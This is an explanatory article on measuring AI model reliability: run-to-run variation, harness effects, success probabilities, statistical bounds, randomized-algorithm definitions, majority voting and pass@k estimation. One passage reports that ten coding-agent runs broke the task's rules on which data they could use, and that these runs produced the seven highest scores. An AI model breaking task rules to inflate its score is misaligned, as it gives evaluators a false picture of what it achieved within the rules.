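# What it means for an AI model to reliably perform a task

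## What is claimed when we say a model can do a task

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a particular task or kind of task, such as fixing bugs in Python code. Companies use these claims to choose models, and AI developers use them to decide what precautions a new model needs before release. For an ordinary program, the meaning of such a claim is usually clear, because a program that sorts a list correctly today will sort the same list correctly tomorrow. But a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots and coding assistants, can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next when given the same instruction. A claim about what it can do therefore needs a definition before anyone can test it.

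In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) asked Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized open-weight model, to make a small fix to Django, a toolkit for building websites in Python. Django's Paginator class splits a long list into pages, and the model had to change it so that a program could loop over the pages directly. The model worked inside a minimal program that let it run commands, and they set it to pick the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) at every step. Two runs matched exactly for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run began to mention searching for the Paginator class, and the other began to mention checking the Django source code. The first run looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed the tests.

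A developer who has tests and needs only one working patch would say that Qwen3-32B can do this task. But someone who plans to accept the first patch it returns would want to know how often its patches work, and two runs are too few to estimate that.

### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation is deliberate. At each step, a language model computes a score for every possible next token, and a sampler picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. A setting called temperature controls how often the sampler picks lower-scoring tokens; at temperature zero, it always picks the top-scoring one. Once two runs differ in one token, the model computes every later token from different text, and small differences grow. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding, typically diverged at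 the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero.

Surprisingly, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the choice of token is not random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, isolates the cause with an experiment. The company's researchers sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

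Computers store decimal numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the low-level routines that do the arithmetic add numbers in an order that depends on the batch's size. That size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores at quiet and busy times, and where two tokens nearly tie, the difference can change which one is chosen. When the researchers used routines whose order of addition does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds on the standard software took 42 seconds with them. A later version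 of the same idea, in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), reduced the average slowdown to about 34%.

A difference like "Queens" versus "New York City" hardly matters in a biography, but in long tasks the same kind of variation can change the result. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports two runs of one coding model at temperature zero on 980 web-development tasks, and 113 of the tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. Some of those differences may come from the test environment rather than the server's arithmetic.

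The wording of a task also affects how often a model succeeds. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) worked with OSWorld, a benchmark on which AI agents operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. One instruction asks the agent to use Google Scholar to add the researcher Yann LeCun to an existing table, but it doesn't fully specify the values and columns that the automatic check requires. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the checks required, GPT-5's success rate per run rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. The choice of worked examples in a prompt can also change a model's answers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, models changed their answer at least once on a large portion of the questions when the experimenters resampled or swapped the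 examples.

Results can also depend on the environment. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reran agents after making purely cosmetic changes to the desktop, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, while Kimi 2.5's share barely changed. In long office workflows, an early mistake changes the starting point for every later step. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

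Last, most capability claims are about a kind of task, and a user who relies on such a claim has her own instance of that task. "Fixes bugs in Python projects" covers the Paginator repair and many others, some much harder. From the tester's point of view, the user's instance is one more random draw.

### Taking the randomness out

The software could be made deterministic, but that would not remove the trouble. A computer's "random" draws come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that fixing the seed, the input and the numerical operations fixes the whole run, so the model will always do the same thing with the same input.

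A model that does the same thing every time may fail every time. Suppose a model multiplies any pair of four-digit numbers correctly on 90% of runs. If its randomness is frozen, and its errors on different pairs are unrelated, it will get about 90% of the pairs right every time and the other 10% wrong every time. A customer with a new pair faces the same one-in-ten risk as before, but can no longer try again for a different answer. The uncertainty is now about which inputs fail, rather than which runs. Even a reworded sentence or a moved window counts as a new input, with its own fixed outcome that nobody knows until someone tries it.

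Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three open models at temperature zero with batch-independent arithmetic. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for OpenCUA (from 12.5% to 18.0%) and UI-TARS-1.5 (from 15.2% to 20.5%), but fell for a small Qwen model (from 22.2% to 16.6%). None came close to solving, in every run, all the tasks it could solve once, presumably because the desktop still varied a little between runs. Temperature zero can also make a model worse. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of Bjarnason and colleagues' tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, in the same surrounding program, while Devstral-2, a larger coding model, showed no difference. Determinism is still useful because it lets researchers replay a failure and study it.

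### What a claim has to fix

We need four terms to answer the Paginator question. A *run* is one complete attempt by a system at one task. The *set-up* is everything held fixed around the model for that run: the prompt, the tools, the temperature and other sampling settings, and the surrounding software. The *success criterion* is the rule for deciding whether the run counts as a success. The *success probability*, p, is the chance that one run on a stated task, in a stated set-up, meets the criterion. The two runs above show little more than that Qwen3-32B's p on the Paginator repair is strictly between 0 and 1.

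The criterion for success deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each result on a million flights the agents never saw. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about which data the agents could use for training, and those ten included the seven highest scores. These runs count as successes if the task is only to predict delays well, but they fail if the task is to do so within the rules, and the best score then drops from 0.8293 to 0.7695 (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

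A single task also differs from a family of tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues define a task narrowly, as a starting state of the computer together with an instruction. A family is a set of such tasks with a rule for how often each one comes up. Its success probability is the average of the individual values of p, weighted by how often each task comes up, so changing the mix can change the result even if the model and the set-up stay the same. A model that repairs short Python files well and long ones badly has no single success rate at "fixing Python bugs" until someone states the proportion of each.

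### The model and the system around it

A model's score can depend heavily on the set-up. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests for AI, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% with one *harness* (the software surrounding the model) and 99.9% with another.

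In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories so that they still fitted. The two headline scores come from different settings of reasoning effort, but matching the settings does not shrink the gap much:

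| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had met the same effect two months before, with an earlier model. As OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tells it, the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, and cut the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game afresh each turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. (These scores compare the number of actions a model needs with the number humans need. They are not success probabilities, though the point about set-ups carries over.)

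A comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% soon spread in the press, but the two scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize seems right to treat Astra's scores as answers to two separate questions: how models from different companies compare through one plain interface, and how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. Sunehag observes that when people say a model knows something, they sometimes mean the trained weights (the numbers set by training) and sometimes the whole workflow around them. He asks that a comparison keep the same boundary throughout. Trained weights can't play games on their own, so every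 score belongs to a model in a set-up, and a claim about what a model can do is incomplete unless it also names the set-up.

### Two models with the same average

Even with a complete description of the set-up, a benchmark average doesn't show how reliably a model performs each task. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two imaginary models that both average 50%. Model A has a probability of success of p = 0.5 on every task. Model B has p = 1 on half the tasks and p = 0 on the other half.

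Model A has a 50% chance of success on every task, so a user who can recognise a correct answer can retry until one appears. Model B always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. Retrying doesn't help with B, but a user who has learned which half it handles can stop checking its answers to those tasks. To show this difference, Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which a model's probability of success, p, is at least a chosen threshold τ.

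One might hope that rerunning the benchmark would tell A from B, since A is random and B is not. It does, but only faintly. On 500 tasks A's score has a standard deviation of √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points, from one complete pass to the next, so it will nearly always land between 45% and 55%. B's score will not move at all. A headline score can stay fairly steady while the result on every single task is a coin toss. For N tasks with average success p̄, the arithmetic behind this is

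p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the success probability on task i. The first term on the right is randomness within tasks, and it alone makes the score move between passes. The second is the difference between easy and hard tasks. For A the whole 0.25 sits in the first term, for B in the second.

Real systems fall in between. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks. It averaged 90.8%, give or take 1.8 points between passes. With the same p on every task, the spread would have been about 4 points, so most of the variance seems to lie between tasks. That puts Astra nearer to B, though the comparison is rough because the scores include some partial credit. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on 500 coding tasks in the better of the two harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues tried. Over five attempts,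 it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once and 15.5% every time. Its score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes, compared with the roughly 2.1 expected if every task had the same p. Roughly half of the variance therefore lay within tasks, though ten passes give only a rough estimate.

### How many runs it takes

If a system succeeds in c of n runs, the natural estimate of its unknown success probability p is c/n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is √(p(1 − p)/n), with c/n substituted for p. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, and intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of experiments. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many runs. Five successes in ten runs give an interval from 19% to 81%, while fifty in a hundred give one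 from 40% to 60%.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of the others. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka started every run in a fresh container, with nothing carried over, and repeated each combination of agent and model 52 times. Even so, they could not rule out changes at the company hosting the model during the experiment. Runs are not independent when an agent can read its earlier attempts, or when a server fault spoils a whole afternoon of runs. In the extreme case, with a fixed seed and deterministic arithmetic, a thousand runs of one prompt all give the same result. Outcomes on different tasks can also be linked. In one *WatchPoint* project, which was among the most extreme cases, a quarter of the tasks passed in one run and none in the other. That looks more like the effect of a single shared cause than of independent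 chance on each task.

For highly reliable systems the formula breaks down. Ten successes in ten runs give a standard error of zero, as if the matter were closed. A different calculation helps. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing n runs without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for q gives the highest failure rate that a clean record still leaves plausible:

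q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ten clean runs leave room for a failure rate of 26% (the shortcut, rough for small n, gives 30%), and a hundred leave room for 3%. To show that a system succeeds 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 runs without a single failure. By the same reckoning, a task that a system solves five times out of five could still have a failure rate of 45%.

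The rule works in reverse for claims that a model *cannot* do something. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports tests of a small coding agent that failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of succeeding at a task will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. When two modified versions of the agent supplied eight more runs of each of the 83 tasks, 7 of the tasks had at least one success, which the paper attributes to chance rather than to the modifications. Failing all eight runs is compatible with a success probability of about 0.3.

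These runs don't measure performance on tasks outside the test. Three thousand clean repetitions of the Paginator repair would establish reliability on that repair only. To support a claim about a whole family of tasks, the tester has to draw new tasks from it in the proportions users will meet them. The rule of three then applies to the average failure rate across the family.

### From a probability to a claim

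A success probability is a number, and "can" is a yes or a no. Researchers have bridged the two in several ways:

- A system can do a task if its chance of success on one run reaches a stated level, such as one half.
- A system can do a task if at least one of k runs succeeds.
- A system can do a task if all of k runs succeed.
- A system can do a task if it succeeds on every input in a stated set, including the inputs an opponent would pick.
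- A system can do a task if it succeeds within a stated budget of computation, tokens, money or time.

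## Primality tests: how a program that flips coins can be said to solve a problem

Long before language models, computer scientists had to decide what it means for an unreliable program to solve a problem. Their standard example is testing whether a number is prime. Encryption software needs primes hundreds of digits long, and it finds them by drawing random numbers and testing each one. Trying every possible divisor would take too long, because a 300-digit number could take about 10¹⁵⁰ divisions. The Miller–Rabin test takes a fraction of a second, but it relies on random choices and can be wrong. Gary Miller published the original version in 1976, and Michael Rabin added the randomness in 1980.

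### One round, on the number 221

The test uses two facts about a prime n, both of which concern remainders after division by n. Any number from 1 to n − 1, raised to the power n − 1, leaves remainder 1. The only remainders whose square leaves remainder 1 are 1 and n − 1, which counts as −1.

To test 221, which is 13 × 17, the program halves 220 until it reaches an odd number, 55. It picks a random number a from 1 to 220 (the *base*), computes a⁵⁵, and squares twice to get a¹¹⁰ and a²²⁰, all modulo 221. If 221 were prime, a²²⁰ would be 1, and either a⁵⁵ would be 1 or the number just before the first 1 would be −1. So the program answers "probably prime" if a⁵⁵ is 1 or −1, or if a¹¹⁰ is −1. Otherwise it answers "composite".

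| Base a | a⁵⁵ | a¹¹⁰ | a²²⁰ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 86 | 103 | 1 | composite |
| 174 | 47 | 220, which is −1 | 1 | probably prime |

Base 18 proves that 221 is composite because it leads to 103, whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 221. If 221 were prime, the only positive numbers below it with that property would be 1 and 220. Bases 1, 21, 47, 174, 200 and 220 fail to detect that 221 is composite, but the other 214 bases succeed. A prime passes the test with every base, so the answer "composite" is always right and only "probably prime" can be wrong.

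### Why a round misses at most a quarter of the time

A remainder modulo 221 is equivalent to a pair of remainders, one modulo 13 and one modulo 17. The number 103 corresponds to −1 modulo 13 and +1 modulo 17, and these different signs show that 221 is composite. There are 16 bases for which a¹¹⁰ is +1 or −1 modulo each prime separately, four for each combination of signs. Every base that fails to show that 221 is composite is among these 16, but the eight with different signs all succeed, so at most half of the 16 can fail.

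A composite with three or more different prime factors has at least eight combinations of signs, and only two of them agree throughout, so at most a quarter of the bases miss. With two prime factors, the signs account for one half. The other half comes from bases for which aⁿ⁻¹ isn't even 1. In notes on a related test, Keith Conrad uses a short argument that works here too. Take one base that fails the condition, and multiply every base that meets it by that one. The products all fail and are all different, so the bases that meet the condition can't outnumber those that don't. (Powers of a single prime need a separate, easier argument.)

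Some composites reach the limit of one quarter. For 91, which is 7 × 13, 18 of the 72 bases that share no factor with it fail to reveal that it is composite. Such numbers are unusual, though. Shyam Narayanan proved that the fraction of failing bases exceeds 5/32 only in three special families of composites.

Each round draws a new random base, so the probability that k rounds all miss a composite is at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for ten rounds. This guarantee depends on drawing a new base each time. A program that always used base 2 would pass 2047 (23 × 89) as prime every time, and an opponent who knew this could supply 2047 on purpose.

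### The definition

In the 1970s, complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, used programs like this to define a class of yes-or-no problems called BPP (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time). A problem belongs to BPP if some program that makes random choices answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input and never takes more steps than a fixed polynomial in the input's length, such as the cube of the number of digits.

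"Every input" includes the ones an opponent would pick, so the standard is worst-case. The 2/3 is a probability over the program's own coin flips, not over inputs, so a program that is always right about 99% of numbers and always wrong about the rest doesn't qualify. The definition also depends on a time limit, because trial division would qualify if the number of steps were unlimited.

A 2002 primality test by Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena flips no coins, is always right and runs in polynomial time. But its running time grows roughly as the sixth power of the number of digits, as Narayanan notes, so in practice people still use tests that flip coins.

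### Amplification by majority vote

A program that is wrong a third of the time sounds useless. But 2/3 is an arbitrary choice, because repetition can push any fixed probability above 1/2 as close to 1 as we like. Run the program 2m + 1 times and take the majority answer. If each run is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

P(m) = Σ C(2m+1, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)²ᵐ⁺¹⁻ʲ, summed over j from m + 1 to 2m + 1,

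where C(2m+1, j) counts the ways to choose which j runs are right. At p = 0.6, three votes are right 65% of the time, 11 votes 75%, and 101 votes about 98%. At p = 0.4 the same numbers of votes are right 35%, 25% and about 2% of the time.

Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, uses an identity that explains the symmetry. Two extra votes can change the result only if the first 2m + 1 split as evenly as possible. If the wrong answer leads by one vote, two correct votes reverse the result, and if the correct answer leads by one, two wrong votes do. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives

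P(m+1) − P(m) = C(2m+1, m+1) · [p(1 − p)]ᵐ⁺¹ · (2p − 1).

Everything before the last factor is positive when p is strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign depends only on whether p is above or below 1/2. With more votes, the majority is more likely to give the program's more likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

The closer p is to 1/2, the more votes are needed. At p = 0.51, it takes about 10,500 votes to be right 98% of the time. BPP therefore requires a fixed margin above 1/2. A larger class, PP, requires only that p exceed 1/2 on every input, and the margin can shrink so fast as inputs grow that no polynomial number of votes is enough.

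### Two other standards

Some programs that make random choices never give a wrong answer, and only their running time varies. Suppose we know that a number is composite and want a base that proves it is composite. The program draws bases at random and checks each one until it finds one that works. Its answer is therefore always right, and since at least three quarters of bases work, it needs at most 4/3 draws on average. A capability claim about such a program has to state a time rather than an error rate. If we stop the program at twice its average running time, the probability that it has finished is at least one half.

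A weaker standard drops the requirement that a program perform well on every input. In 1986 Leonid Levin introduced a theory of average-case complexity, in which each problem has a probability distribution over its inputs and the program has to be fast only on average. (Precisely, some fixed positive power of the running time, divided by the input's length, must have a finite average.) Later variants also let the program be wrong on a small share of inputs. Such a claim means little unless it specifies the distribution. For example, half of all whole numbers are even, so a program that always answers "2" finds a factor of half of them, but it can't factor the products of two large primes that some encryption relies on.

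### Can a language model meet the definition?

Nobody can prove that a language model's p exceeds 1/2 on every input. The bound for Miller–Rabin follows from the arithmetic of remainders and covers even composites that nobody has tested. No comparable theory connects a model's weights to its answers. Testers can estimate p on the inputs they try, but even Go programs stronger than any human lose badly on some inputs.

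Some of the mathematics carries over to language models. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, treat repeated runs of one prompt, each in a fresh context, as independent draws with a fixed probability of error. That seems reasonable for a single question. A judge, which could be another language model, then votes several times on whether each answer is correct. On three small tasks with a Qwen model, the error rates matched their formulas. But they simulated the judge by taking the true verdict and flipping it at random a quarter of the time. With independent errors at that rate, 17 votes reduce the chance of accepting a wrong answer to about 1%. A real judge may accept a particular wrong answer in most of its votes, and extra votes then make acceptance nearly certain.

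### Voting over a model's own answers

Majority voting over a language model's answers is called self-consistency. The user samples several chains of reasoning and keeps the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an early success in which 40 samples raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

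When a question has many possible answers, p doesn't need to exceed 1/2 for the vote to be right. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. A model with p = 0.3 therefore wins the vote if each wrong answer comes up less often than that, while one with p = 0.4 loses it if a single wrong answer comes up half the time. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that more varied attempts can raise the chance that at least one is right while leaving the vote no more accurate, or even less so.

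In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) estimated what unlimited voting would achieve. They ran 11 open-weight models at least 80 times per problem and discarded answers that their software couldn't read. AIME 2025 has 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 of the GPQA science questions, each with four options.

| Model | AIME 2025, one run | AIME 2025, unlimited votes | GPQA Diamond, one run | GPQA Diamond, unlimited votes |
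|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4% | 90.0% | 64.2% | 72.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3% | 83.3% | 65.8% | 72.7% |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 74.7% | 80.0% | 67.0% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8% | 90.0% | 72.0% | 73.2% |

The gains on AIME are large, and most of them require few votes. On another set of mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B did as well when it stopped early once the answers agreed, after three runs on average, as when it always ran ten times. But even with unlimited votes, accuracy stays below 100% in every case. On three of the 30 AIME problems, GPT-OSS-20B's most common answer is wrong, so adding votes won't correct it.

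A good average doesn't guarantee that voting helps, either. In one of Liu's examples, with two possible answers per question, p is 0.8 on 60% of the questions and 0.3 on the rest. A single run is right 60% of the time. Five votes raise this to 63%, but unlimited votes bring it back to 60%, because the majority answer to the harder questions is then always wrong. In the limit, the score is the share of questions with p above 1/2, which is close to what Dragoi and colleagues call Cover@0.5.

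### When voting hurts

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled two models 64 times on each GPQA Diamond question. Compared with a single run, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. The Qwen result is more informative because Llama was barely better than guessing on a single run. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards.

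Small votes can also produce a winner without a majority. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) found that the winning answer had at most two votes out of five on 72% of prompts for a small Qwen model and 47% for a Gemma model. These figures were 84% and 62% when the models' weights were stored at lower precision, which makes a model cheaper to run.

Newer models reason at length before they answer, and this changes how often voting hurts. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, so that the weights stayed the same, and ran each problem eight times across five benchmarks. The share of problems with fewer than half the runs correct fell from an average of 36.9% without reasoning to 13.6% with it. But the remaining wrong answers matched each other more often. On one mathematics benchmark, two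 wrong answers from the smaller model matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. Across all eight models in the study, voting found the right answer on about 14% of mostly-wrong problems for the models without reasoning and 10% for those with it, a gap that could be chance. Voting almost never gave a wrong answer to a problem that a model mostly got right. For a reasoning model, voting looks fairly safe on average, though it does little for the problems the model usually gets wrong.

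A user can't easily tell which problems those are, because a model may agree with itself and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses 50 samples per question from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 on GPQA Diamond. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Students had collected these samples for a course without recording the exact model version, but when Ding reran the test on 48 questions with the version fixed, agreement was again high and accuracy was 48%. Stronger models have the problem too. Bahuguna describes a 2026 study in which Zhang and colleagues tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. The models were right about nine times in ten, but 60% of their errors were answers that stayed largely the same when the researchers reworded the question.

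A dependable way to check answers would help more than extra votes. In a separate test, Komiyama and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B five times on each AIME 2025 problem. The majority answer was right 85% of the time. A checker that picked the correct answer whenever it appeared among the five would have scored 91%.

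## Code generators: counting one success in many attempts

A program is easier to check than most answers because a computer can run it. OpenAI based a scoring method on this in 2021. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model further trained on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Descendants of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types.

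Until then, researchers had mostly compared the text of a generated program with the text of a reference solution. But programs that look different can do the same thing, and changing one character can make a program behave differently. Chen and colleagues computed a standard measure of text overlap for Codex's programs and found that right and wrong programs often got similar scores, so they ran the programs instead. They wrote 164 short problems by hand and called the set HumanEval. Each problem gives the model a function's name and description, and the model has to write the rest. The function is then checked with *unit tests*, an average of 7.7 per problem, which call it with a known input and compare the result with the expected one.

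Chen and colleagues also let the model try more than once. Following earlier work by Kulal and colleagues, they counted a problem as solved if any of k programs passed all its tests, and called the share of solved problems pass@k. Programmers rarely get code right the first time, and Chen and colleagues saw repeated sampling as a rough stand-in for how they write, test and fix it. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per problem. With 100 programs per problem, it solved 70.2% according to the paper's abstract and 72.3% according to its results table. By 2023 several code models scored above 90% at k = 100, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023).

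### From one attempt to k

Suppose a model has success probability p on a task, and its runs are independent. One run fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Chen and colleagues print three HumanEval problems with Codex's success probability on each, and the formula gives the rest of this table.

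| Task | p | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 0.9 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Add up the odd numbers in a list's even positions | 0.17 | 84% | almost 100% |
| Undo a function that rotates letters in groups of three | 0.005 | 5% | 39% |

To calculate pass@10 for a whole benchmark, one has to apply the formula to each task and then average the results. The three values of p average 36%, and a model with p = 0.36 on every task would have a pass@10 of 99%, but the pass@10 column averages only 63%. Similarly, if Codex had succeeded 28.8% of the time on every HumanEval problem, its pass@10 would have been about 97%, but Chen and colleagues measured 46.8%. Much of the 28.8% average came from problems Codex nearly always solved, where extra attempts add little.

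The best sampling temperature also depends on k. For a mid-sized Codex model, a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100. A higher temperature produces more bad programs but also more varied ones, and pass@k needs only one correct program among the k. Model rankings can change with k too. In the figures that the survey collects, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scores higher than Code Llama Python 13B at k = 1 (47.0% to 43.3%) but lower at k = 100 (92.1% to 94.1%).

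### Estimating pass@k

Nobody knows p, so testers have to estimate pass@k from runs. The simplest method is to make k runs and see whether any succeeds, but a single yes or no per task is a noisy measurement. Chen and colleagues made n = 200 runs per task, counted the successes c, and asked what would have happened if they had kept only k of the 200, chosen at random. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k runs, and C(n − c, k) of those choices contain only failures. The estimate is

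1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

On average, this gives exactly the right answer. Any particular set of k runs contains only failures with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the expected share of all-failure sets is also (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds in two of ten runs has an estimated pass@5 of about 78%. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the runs, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them include neither success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252.

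It is tempting to put c/n into the first formula instead. Here that gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The lower figure comes from treating the ten runs as a pool from which the same failed program can come up several times, as if it were new evidence of failure each time. A smaller case shows that this method is wrong on average. Let p be 1/2 and make two runs to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 75%:

| Successes in two runs | Probability | Estimate using c/n | Estimate by counting sets |
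|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 62.5% | 75% |

The error shrinks as n grows, so a tester who uses c/n can make a model look better by running it more times. That would matter for comparisons, because the number of runs varies a lot. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the developers of StarCoder, a code model, used 200 runs per problem for open models and 20 for models available only through a company's servers. But most published scores are for k = 1, where both formulas reduce to c/n and a small n only adds noise.

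An estimate that is right on average can still be far off on a hard task. With p = 0.005, the true value of pass@100 is 39%. But there is a 37% chance that 200 runs contain no success, which makes the estimate zero, and a single success makes it 50%.

### What happens with thousands of attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested much larger values of k. It used SWE-bench Lite, among other benchmarks, which is a set of 300 real problem reports from Python projects on GitHub. To solve a task, the model has to edit the project's code so that it passes the project's own tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

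On other tasks, the models made up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt at each, and 7.1% with 10,000. But none of the eight models in the Pythia family, which had seen less code in training, solved any of the same problems.

These curves rise more slowly than the single-task formula might suggest. On one task, each further attempt multiplies the chance that all attempts fail by 1 − p, so that chance falls exponentially. Across a whole benchmark, Brown and colleagues often found something closer to a power law, in which, for large k, each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the unsolved share by roughly the same proportion.

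Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the spread of p across tasks. The simplest case is a benchmark where p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The average chance that all k attempts fail is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1/(k + 1).

Nine attempts leave 10% of the tasks unsolved, and 99 attempts leave 1%. If p were 0.5 on every task, nine attempts would leave only 0.2%. The easy tasks are solved early, and after k attempts most of the remaining tasks have a p of around 1/k or less. How fast the unsolved share falls therefore depends on how many tasks have a very small p. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the unsolved share falls like k⁻ᵇ exactly when the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like pᵇ⁻¹; in the example above, b = 1. They checked this on Brown and colleagues'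 data for Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, and the values of p were concentrated near zero as predicted.

A tester can therefore fit a distribution to the values of p and use it to forecast pass@k for a k much larger than the number of attempts run. On synthetic data, where the right exponent was known, this cut the relative error by about a factor of ten compared with fitting a line to the curve. The forecast relies on a guess about tasks with no observed successes. If p is zero on some of them, the curve levels off below 100%, but if p is only tiny, the curve keeps rising.

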